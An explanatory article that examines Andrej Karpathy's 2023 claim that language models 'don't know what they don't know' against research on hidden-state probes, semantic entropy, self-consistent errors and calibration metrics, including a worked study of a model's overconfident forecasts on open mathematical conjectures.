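# Do Language Models Have an Internal Signal of Their Own Uncertainty? Karpathy's 2023 Claim and the Evidence

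## What would count as a language model knowing that it is wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of the answers are false. In a talk in May 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that language models "don't know what they don't know". Other researchers, before and since, have looked for signs that they do. Their findings are hard to weigh without some idea of how a model arrives at an answer and what "know" could mean for a program.

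### How a model produces text

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). A common word is often a single token, while a rare drug name may take several.

At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. These are called token probabilities, and each is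 the probability that the token comes next in the text.

Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. At a temperature of 0.5 the toy model would give "cat" a probability of about 0.86, and at 2 only about 0.50. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer has a tiny probability even when nothing in it is doubtful.

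The model does most of its computation before it produces the scores. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer gathers information from earlier positions in the text (this step is called attention), processes the result, and adds the output to the list. The word "bank" starts out with the same list everywhere, but a few layers up its list differs depending on whether "river" or "deposited money" came before it. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A final step converts the top layer's hidden state into the scores for the vocabulary. The numbers in a hidden state have no preassigned meanings, but anyone with the model's files can record them.

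### Two stages of training, and hallucination

Developers build a language model in two stages (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). In pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and then with rewards, which may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers human raters would prefer.

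Pre-training favours likely text, which is not always true. When a model produces a plausible falsehood, people call it a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word in this sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and note that such errors have little in common with hallucination in human perception. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give the date only if it knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

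Some writers also use "hallucination" for claims that a supplied document does not support, whether or not they are true. Post-training can substantially reduce hallucination in this sense. Türkoğlu cites a rate of 41% for GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, and 21% for InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from it.

### One question, three places to look

Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS, with the mutation G12C. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe asking a model "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Under identical instructions, the model sometimes gives the correct answer, G12C, and sometimes answers G12D, which is a different mutation.

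Suppose a model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and gives the correct next token, "C", a probability of 0.55 and "D" a probability of 0.40 (the figures are invented). Sampling will then produce the right answer in slightly more than half of runs. Where could an observer see that the answer is unreliable?

One place to look for this signal is the model's output probabilities. A probability of 0.55 on the decisive letter is a warning, for example. But a model spreads probability over wordings as well as facts. If the candidates for the start of the answer are "Sotorasib", "The" and "KRAS", a split among them doesn't show whether the model is unsure about the mutation. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are all the same answer. They therefore sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure the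 spread over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that repeated sampling can also often approximate a model's probabilities when a company does not release them.

Researchers also look for the signal in the hidden states. They record these while the model answers many questions with known answers, then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden states alone. The final probabilities are a function of the last hidden state, so the hidden states contain at least as much information as the probabilities do. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra information improves a classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model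 from Alibaba, on the factual questions of a test called PopQA, a classifier using the meanings of sampled answers scored 0.922. Adding features of the token probabilities raised this to 0.929, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.965. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on another set of trivia questions, the same three steps gave 0.882, 0.894 and 0.899. The sampled answers alone were thus already informative, and each addition improved the score, though sometimes only very slightly.

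The last place is stated confidence. A user can ask how sure the model is, and the model will write "90%" or "fairly sure". The model generates this answer token by token, like any other text, rather than reading it off the 0.55. The sampled letter goes back into the model as input, but its probability does not. While generating "90%", the model can still draw on the hidden states from earlier positions through attention, so there is a route from its internal state to the stated number. Only experiments can show whether training has taught a model to use that route.

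### Four claims in one phrase

"The model knows it is wrong" can assert any of these:

- A signal exists. Something the model computes differs between the answers it gets right and the answers it gets wrong.
- The signal is reliable. It also separates right from wrong on new questions and in new subjects, beyond the set on which researchers found it.
- The model acts on the signal. When the signal points to an error, the model declines to answer, looks something up or revises.
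- The model reports the signal. The confidence it puts into words rises and falls with the signal.

A probe can show that a signal exists, and testing the probe on new questions can show whether the signal is reliable. To show that a model acts on the signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Finding that the model declines to answer more often when the signal is strong is not enough, since both could depend on something else, such as how obscure the question is.

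Psychologists draw similar distinctions when they study metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), they separate monitoring (judging how well one is doing) from control (acting on that judgment). They also distinguish two aspects of monitoring, which are how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely it matches the actual rate of success (calibration). Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some papers use the word for little more than a prompt that tells the model to check its work. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether models have metacognition even when their results are consistent.

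A language model could have a fairly reliable internal signal that it is wrong and still not report it. Suppose a model answers questions about the years in which towns were founded. It is usually right about cities, but for obscure villages it produces a plausible year. A researcher finds a quantity in the hidden states that is high before nine in ten of the wrong answers and low before nine in ten of the right ones, and the pattern also holds for questions about battles and bridges. Yet when a user asks how sure the model is, it writes "95%" every time. This could happen if pre-training left a trace of how often each name occurred, but the example answers in post-training all sounded certain. If the same model ran a web search whenever the quantity was high, and still wrote "95%", it would act on the signal without reporting it. A model that added "I may be mistaken" to every answer would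 express doubt that was not based on any signal.

Something close to the first version happens in real models. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier step with a wrong result, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large. In all five model set-ups, a probe on the hidden states distinguished the altered problems from the unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But the models' stated confidence clustered at two values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as answers with the low one.

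However, the same probe did barely better than chance at distinguishing tampered problems that ended in a wrong final answer from those that did not. It had detected an error in the preceding text, which is different from detecting that the coming answer is wrong. The tampered problems also contained different numbers from the clean ones, so a probe could in principle have relied on surface clues. Goel and colleagues tested for this by training the probe on four types of error and trying it on a fifth, and it still detected the errors.

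*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) finds a similar split during the training of a small model of classical Chinese. As training went on, the model's predictions distinguished unfamiliar events from familiar ones more sharply, and the ratio measuring this rose from 1.21 to 1.50. The rate of uncertainty expressions in its text stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. These figures come from only three test items, so they are more an illustration than a result.

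All four claims use "know" in a functional sense, to describe what a system computes and what the computation does. The word implies nothing about experience, any more than "detects" does when we say that a smoke alarm detects smoke. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) uses similarly careful wording when it credits models with something that "functions like metacognitive monitoring".

### Uncertain is not the same as wrong

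Liang and colleagues define a model's uncertainty as the spread of its predictions, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. Correctness is agreement with the world, so measuring the spread cannot establish it. In the sotorasib example, the model's state just before the last letter is the same whether the letter drawn is "C" or "D". An uncertainty score taken at that point can show that the two letters are about equally likely, but not which one will be drawn.

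The opposite case is more troublesome. Suppose the model gives "D" a probability of 0.99 and writes "KRAS G12D" on every run, but the answer is wrong. The spread is close to zero despite the error. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that change from run to run, and say that semantic entropy does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text repeated a misconception.

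Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not, and in some cases they rose slightly.

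Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not remove the problem either. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing the weights. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the smaller model on a hard four-option science test, the chance of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

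A missing definition can have much the same effect. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on definitions it had not been given. Disagreement among ten sampled answers separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.616, and stated confidence did no better, at 0.617. Where the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC for stated confidence fell to 0.463, slightly worse than chance. This is about what one would expect, since the model has learned the word's ordinary meaning, which supports a confident answer.

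Hidden states are better than the spread of answers at revealing self-consistent errors, but these errors remain harder to detect than varying ones. On science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC of a probe trained on the model's hidden states fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding the hidden states of a second model that had processed the same answers raised the probe's AUROC for self-consistent errors to 0.87. The second model's hidden states contained information about the errors that the probe had not found in the first model's. Different models seldom share these errors. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong, Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6%.

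## What did Karpathy claim in 2023, and what did he base it on?

Karpathy made the claim on 23 May 2023 at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. A former director of AI at Tesla, he had returned to OpenAI that year. Half of the slides for his talk, *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), explain how companies train assistants such as ChatGPT, and the other half advise developers on how to use them. The claim comes near the start of the advice. Karpathy thought prompting largely makes up for differences between human brains and language models, and the claim describes one of those differences.

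### A sentence about California and Alaska

Karpathy asked his audience to imagine writing a blog post that contains the sentence "California's population is 53 times that of Alaska." One slide breaks the writer's work into twelve steps. The writer decides to compare the two states and sees that she needs both populations. She knows she probably doesn't remember them, so she looks them up on Wikipedia and finds 39.2 million for California and 0.74 million for Alaska. She also knows she can't do the division in her head, so she uses a calculator and gets 53. That is a large ratio, but California is the most populous state, so she accepts it. Then she starts a sentence, finds the phrasing awkward, deletes it and writes a better one.

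Two of these steps depend on the writer knowing the limits of her own memory and arithmetic. In two others, she checks the number and the wording. None of this shows in the finished sentence, which is all that ends up in a training set.

A language model processes the sentence as about eleven tokens, by Karpathy's rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of a word. The model makes one pass through its layers for each token, so it does roughly as much computation for "53" as for "of". Karpathy said there were about 80 layers and that this was "still not too much".

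Karpathy did not mention a further difficulty. The ratio is the fourth word of the sentence and "Alaska" is the last, so unless Alaska has already come up in the text, a model has to write the number before the name of the state it depends on. The human writer worked out the number before she began the sentence.

### The claim and its grounds

On the next slide, Karpathy wrote of language models: "They don't know what they don't know, they imitate the next token". He also wrote there that they don't know what they are good at, don't reflect, don't check whether a result is sensible, and don't correct their mistakes along the way. In the talk itself, Karpathy (2023) called them "token simulators".

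He gave three grounds for this:

- Training text leaves out the writer's inner monologue. The model learns from the sentence about California, without the steps that led to it.
- Each token gets about the same amount of computation. A person can spend several minutes on "53" and no time at all on "of", but a model can't.
- Training rewards imitation of the text, whether or not the text is true.

Karpathy inferred how models behave from how they are trained, and cited no experiment for the claim. He did refer to research elsewhere in the talk, such as OpenAI's finding that people prefer the answers of models trained on human feedback, and a week-old paper on having a model explore several lines of reasoning.

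He also qualified the claim. He wrote on the slide that models don't reproduce the writer's behaviour "by default", and he repeated the phrase when he spoke about correcting mistakes. Later in the talk, when he recommended giving models calculators and search tools, he said that they "by default, may not know what they don't know". He therefore advised developers to tell the model in the prompt that it is bad at mental arithmetic and to explain how to call the calculator. The slide for this part has the word "know" in quotation marks.

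"Language models do not know when they are wrong" is a paraphrase of the talk that somewhat changes its meaning. Karpathy's wording is about gaps in knowledge. The writer in his example is aware, before she looks anything up, that she doesn't remember the population of Alaska. Knowing when one is wrong is about a particular answer already given, and Karpathy said almost the opposite of the paraphrase about mistakes already made. The two abilities are different, because a model could accurately identify its general weaknesses, such as obscure dates and long division, and still miss the error in a given date. It could also find a mistake on rereading a sum that it had no reason to expect trouble with.

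### "They know when they've screwed up"

A few minutes after the claim, Karpathy said that language models "know when they've screwed up". His example was a request for a poem that does not rhyme. The model may write one that rhymes anyway, but if the user asks whether it met the assignment, Karpathy said, GPT-4 "knows very well" that it did not and offers to try again. He put it more cautiously on his slide, where he wrote that models, especially GPT-4, can often recognise later that an answer did not work out.

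Karpathy attributed this to bad luck in sampling. Unlike the writer in the California example, who can delete a bad phrase, a model can't remove a token it has sampled and has to continue from there. He allowed that a model might know partway through that its text was not going to work out, and still continue.

Karpathy made a similar concession about the quality of answers. The training text for a physics question may include both a student's wrong solution and an expert's correct one. He began to say that transformers (the type of network behind these models) can't tell the difference, then corrected himself. He said they know about both kinds of solution but imitate both by default, so a developer should ask for an expert's answer.

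This is compatible with Karpathy's statement that "they don't know what they don't know" if he was using "know" in two senses. In one, the model can distinguish a poem that meets the assignment from one that doesn't, and in the other, it uses that distinction without being told to. Karpathy added that without a prompt the model "doesn't even know", and that it doesn't know to go back and revisit its answer. A model may therefore have a signal that something went wrong, and report it on request, but not act on it unasked.

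However, the poem is weaker evidence for an internal signal than it seems, because anyone can tell whether a poem rhymes by rereading it. GPT-4 could have noticed the problem that way even if nothing inside it had registered it during writing. Rereading a factual error, such as the claim that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, gives the model no new evidence about the drug. To notice the mistake, the model needs another source of information, such as a trace of how weakly it recalled the mutation.

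Asking "did you meet the assignment?" may also suggest that the answer is no. A test of whether GPT-4 really recognised its failures would need to ask the same question about poems that met the assignment, and count how often it still answered no. Karpathy presented the poem as an illustration and gave no such count.

Earlier in the talk, Karpathy had said that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A person who can't write a good haiku about paperclips may still be able to pick the best of several. He suggested this as a reason why training models on human comparisons of answers works. It would also explain why a model can spot a rhyme that it failed to avoid. But it only helps when the judge can see what makes an answer good, and for an isolated fact the judge often can't.

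### Do the grounds support the conclusion?

Karpathy's claim could mean that a model doesn't check its work or say that it is unsure unless someone prompts it to. It could also mean, more strongly, that nothing the model computes differs between its right and wrong answers. His three reasons support the weaker reading fairly well but give almost no support to the stronger one.

A model that has learned mostly from finished sentences, without the writer's internal monologue, will tend to write finished sentences. We should therefore not expect it to stop and write "I don't remember this, let me look it up", even if it has an internal signal of its uncertainty.

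Web text does contain some of the monologue, including many forum posts that begin "I'm not sure, but", as well as worked solutions and corrections. A model can learn to imitate these, but the doubt in a forum post belongs to the person who wrote it. Someone who has never looked up the population of Alaska may hedge about a number that the model has learned from hundreds of pages, and a local historian may confidently state a date that appears only once in the model's training data. A model that imitates such text learns to hedge where people do, which may not be where the model is likely to be wrong. This strengthens Karpathy's case on the weak reading, since it suggests that even the hedges a model produces may have little to do with its own reliability.

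Equal computation per token leaves time for a quick check before a token appears, but not a long one. The same pass through the layers that retrieves a population could also register how strongly the place and the number were associated, without additional layers. The limit also applies to each token, not to the whole answer. Karpathy relied on this when he advised developers to have models write out their reasoning because transformers "need tokens to think".

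As Karpathy words it, the argument relies mostly on the appeal to imitation, and I think this is where it most clearly fails to support the strong reading.

A training objective does not determine which computations a model uses to earn the reward. A model can better imitate a text about the populations of US states if it has learned those populations. When it has not learned one, it does best by spreading its probability over several plausible numbers, so imitation can produce probabilities that reflect how often the model is right. The imitation objective is therefore, if anything, a reason to expect some internal sign of what the model does not know.

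Earlier in the same talk, Karpathy said that predicting the next token forces a network to learn a great deal about the structure of text and the concepts in it. If a network can learn concepts by imitating text, it could also learn a measure of how reliable that knowledge is.

The description also fits base models better than the assistants Karpathy was recommending. He had just explained that one stage of ChatGPT's training uses rewards to raise the probability of the tokens in its high-scoring answers. In that stage, the model learns from its own text instead of imitating human text. This could make it more or less likely to admit ignorance, depending on which answers score well.

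The strong conclusion doesn't follow, as a single counterexample shows. The imaginary model in the previous section could have learned purely by imitating text without any monologue, with equal computation per token, yet most of the founding years it invented could be detected from its hidden states. Karpathy's argument can't settle whether real models have such a signal, so we need experiments to find out.

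### Dreams, and a number that does not exist

In November 2023 Karpathy gave an introductory talk for a general audience. His slides, *Intro to LLMs* (Karpathy, 2023), show a network "dreaming" internet documents, one of which looks like an Amazon product page. According to the transcript in Fafadalilian's *Andrej_Karpathy_voice*, he pointed out that the title, author and ISBN (the number that identifies a book) were all made up. The network has learned that a number of about that length follows "ISBN", so it puts one in.

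Another dream describes the blacknose dace. Karpathy looked it up and found that the fish is real and the description roughly correct, although the text did not appear word for word in the training set. He said that some of what a network writes is memorised and some is not, and "you don't exactly know which is which". Here "you" is the reader, who can't tell from the text whether the ISBN or the fish description is accurate, since both are fluent and specific. But the network's probabilities might well differ between the two. If it hasn't memorised a particular ISBN, it would likely spread its probability over many digits at each step.

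Karpathy also said in the talk that researchers know every mathematical operation in the network but don't really know what its billions of parameters are doing. That is a good reason not to conclude from the training objective alone that the network has no internal signal of uncertainty. He described how GPT-4 correctly names Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but answers that it doesn't know when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. So an assistant in 2023 did sometimes decline to answer. The example also shows that "what the model knows" is less clear-cut than it sounds, because GPT-4 could produce this fact when asked about Cruise but not when asked about his mother.

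On 9 December 2023 Karpathy went further in a post on X, which Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that hallucination is, in some sense, all that language models do, because "they are dream machines". A prompt starts the dream, and the result is usually useful. People speak of hallucination only when the result is false, but the model is "doing what it always does". The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reported that he contrasted this with a search engine, which can only return existing documents and so has a "creativity problem".

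A model uses the same procedure to write true and false sentences, but its internal values may still differ between the two. The post explains why a model can write something false without malfunctioning, but it leaves open whether those values could be used to detect false sentences.

### From missing self-knowledge to a neuron without a wire

By July 2024 Karpathy was treating the problem as one that better training could solve. In *Jagged Intelligence*, he discussed models that solve hard mathematical problems but fail at easy ones, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. He thought the biggest cause was probably "the present lack of 'cognitive self-knowledge'". He blamed this lack on training assistants to imitate human labellers on an ever larger scale, and pointed to Meta's work on hallucination in its Llama 3.1 models as an example of a better approach.

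Karpathy explained what he meant in a February 2025 video, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. He made up a name, Orson Kovats, and asked Falcon 7B, an old open model, who this was. In the first answer Kovats was an American science fiction writer, in the second a character from a 1950s television show, and in the third a former minor league baseball player. Karpathy commented that the model doesn't know, and that it imitates the confident style of the answers in its training set.

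He then asked ChatGPT the same question, and it started a web search. When he told it not to use any tools, it answered that it did not know of such a person. Developers had evidently improved something between the two models.

Karpathy explained the improvement by suggesting that a network might have "a pretty good model of its self knowledge". He said one could imagine a neuron that activates when the model is uncertain. In his account, this neuron isn't "wired up" to the model saying that it doesn't know, so the model gives its best guess and sounds sure of it. The remedy he described is to add training examples in which "I don't know" is the right answer to a question the model can't answer.

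Karpathy's 2025 account keeps the weak reading of his 2023 claim and explicitly rejects the strong one. In 2023 he presented the failure as a consequence of imitating text. In 2025 he still called the models "statistical token tumblers", but he attributed the failure to the connection between an internal signal and the model's words, which a fairly small number of examples could repair.

Karpathy introduced the neuron as something to imagine, and later as something "we presume exists", adding that empirically this was probably the case. He appears to have inferred this from the fact that the remedy works. If a few examples of "I don't know" teach a model to decline new questions that it would have got wrong, the simplest explanation is that training has connected the words to something the model was already computing. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such a neuron exists.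 The signal could be spread over many neurons, or training could have taught the model a cruder rule, such as declining whenever a name looks unfamiliar. That rule would work well for Orson Kovats but miss errors about famous people. Researchers have since looked directly for neurons that signal uncertainty.

A second demonstration in the video shows why the cruder rule would not be enough. Karpathy asked Mistral 7B, another small open model, which team the ice hockey player Dominik Hasek had played for, and got the Buffalo Sabres three times out of three. When he asked how many Stanley Cups Hasek had won, the model's output was four on one run and none on another. The correct answer is two. The name was equally familiar in both questions, so a useful signal has to depend on the particular fact and not only on the person.

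In the California example, the writer looks up the populations because she knows that she doesn't remember them. Karpathy said in 2023 that a developer has to tell a model to do this in the prompt. In the 2025 video, less than two years later, ChatGPT searched for Orson Kovats without being told to, and it answered the question about Hasek's Stanley Cups correctly from memory. Karpathy supposed that it was confident enough in that fact not to search. He attributed the skill to training on perhaps a few thousand conversations that show when and how to search.

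### Later remarks

Karpathy discussed the psychology of language models again in June 2025, in a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. His notes to *Software Is Changing (Again)* (Karpathy, 2025) describe models as "stochastic simulations of people", superhuman in some ways and fallible in others. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang (2025) lists jagged intelligence as one of the two main problems Karpathy raised and links it to the 2024 post about missing self-knowledge.

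Two of Karpathy's statements from late 2025, both quoted by Willison (2026), are relevant to the grounds for his 2023 claim. In an October interview, he still said that developers train these systems "by imitation of humans" and that coding agents had many cognitive deficits. But in a December review of the year, he described a major new stage of training in which models earn rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. He wrote that under this training they learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they figure things out.

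That removes much of the basis for the 2023 argument for such models. They write out their own monologue, they can spend more tokens on a hard step than on an easy one, and they are rewarded for correct answers, whether or not those answers resemble human text. The change affects whether a model checks its work without being prompted, which was the part of the claim that the argument supported. It does not guarantee that the model will detect a false fact that no calculation can expose. Karpathy's 2026 posts in Willison's collection are mostly about coding agents and the cost of training, and none of them covers whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge.

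## How do researchers measure whether confidence matches accuracy?

To test whether models know what they don't know, researchers have to compare confidence with results over many questions. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it should rain on about 80 out of 100 such days. Similarly, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct predictions equals that confidence.

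Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, has to be scored separately from calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers. If it assigns 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every error.

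### From a list of questions to a comparison

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard scores need only two inputs for each question, which are a confidence and a verdict on the answer. A typical study goes like this:

1. Choose questions whose answers someone can check.
2. Have the model answer each question, and record a confidence. This can be a token probability, the output of a probe or a number that the model states.
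3. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
4. Group the answers by confidence, for example all those between 0.80 and 0.89.
5. In each group, compare the average confidence with the share of right answers.

Researchers draw a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct answers against the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it.

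Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did this with unsolved mathematics problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures, half little known and half fairly well known, in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations. They told it to include only conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance that it could find a proof or disproof, and it gave each one a probability between 0.50 and 0.99.

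Over the next three weeks, instances of the model worked on all 100, searching the literature, running computations and reviewing each other's arguments. Grading is difficult because an open conjecture has no answer key, so the researchers had every accepted solution written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

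Eight of the conjectures had already been settled before the model gave its forecasts, and five others had faulty statements, which left 87. The average forecast for these was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found 9 in three weeks, a rate of 0.103 and about a sixth of what it had predicted.

### Three scores for the same forecasts

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

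ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total. Khaitan and colleagues used five groups:

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
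| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Multiplying each gap by the number of problems in its group gives 20.0, 10.8, 9.3, 3.6 and 0.9. These add up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The model was overconfident in all five groups, so the ECE equals the average forecast minus the success rate.

ECE does not measure discrimination. It can also hide errors within a group, since overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others.

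The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between each forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A solved conjecture with a forecast of 0.85 adds only 0.0225 to the sum, while the unsolved one with a forecast of 0.90 adds 0.81. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, because the forecast differs from the outcome by 0.5 either way. The model scored 0.351, so its forecasts were worse than always saying 50%.

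The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its true probabilities. But it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and it depends on how hard the questions are. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that small models could easily get good Brier scores when judging their own solutions to programming problems. Nearly all of the solutions were wrong, so a model could score well by always giving low confidence.

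AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, measures discrimination alone. Ties count half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a right answer and s⁻ is the score of a wrong one. With 9 solved and 78 unsolved conjectures, there are 702 pairs to compare. For example, a solved conjecture from the 0.80–0.89 group outranks all 72 unsolved ones in the three groups below it. Khaitan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.714 over all pairs. The average forecast was 0.70 for the solved conjectures and 0.61 for the unsolved ones.

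An AUROC of 0.714 is compatible with an ECE of 0.513 because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but lowers the ECE over the same five groups to about 0.044 and the Brier score to about 0.088. The ranking contributed little to that Brier score, since a forecaster who knew the success rate in advance and said 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

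Ranking the conjectures by forecast could still save effort. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75 (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). According to Khaitan and colleagues, high forecasts often reflected a mathematical structure that the model could exploit, but the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, it gave 0.85 to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid and reduced it to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but could not prove those conditions.

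### How far the conjecture study goes

The evidence for overconfidence is strong, because even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate (5.5% to 18.5%) is far below the average forecast of 61.7%. However, this result applies to problems the model selected itself. Asking for 100 conjectures with at least a 50% chance of success may have pushed the forecasts up, because a model that could find only 20 such conjectures would have had to inflate its forecasts for the other 80 to complete the list.

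The design also excluded forecasts below 50%. The model might have given accurate forecasts of 5% for hundreds of conjectures that it left out, and the study could not have detected this.

The evidence for discrimination is much weaker because it depends on nine successes from only six groups of related problems. One argument settled two linked conjectures, and another settled three. To account for this, Khaitan and colleagues sorted 92 conjectures (the 87 and the five with faulty statements) into 66 groups of related problems, then drew groups at random 100,000 times and recalculated the AUROC each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

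Almost all the successes were among the little-known conjectures. The model solved only one of the better-known ones, and its forecast for that one was 0.50, the lowest the design allowed. The paper also doesn't specify how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on conjectures it had rated highly, that could explain some of the ranking.

### Repairing calibration with a single number

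Subtracting 0.5 worked well above because we already knew the results. A fair correction has to be fitted on one set of questions and tested on another. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which applies the temperature setting from sampling, written T, to the model's score z for each option:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme. With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.80 becomes 0.67. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes how to choose T. Researchers take a fresh set of questions with known answers and pick the T that gives the correct options the highest average log probability. The model has to get some of these questions wrong, because otherwise the best T would be zero, which would make it completely certain of every answer.

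The option with the highest score stays the highest at any temperature, so the answers and their accuracy don't change. With two options, the order of the confidences across questions doesn't change either, as the example shows, so AUROC stays the same even though calibration can improve a great deal. This holds for a fixed set of answers, but raising the temperature used for sampling may lead the model to write different answers, which can change both accuracy and AUROC.

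Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, can correct much of the miscalibration when a model is uniformly overconfident. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, and it reduced the network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also generally outperformed more flexible methods on image tasks. Kadavath and colleagues found that, on three tests, a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of an assistant trained on human feedback.

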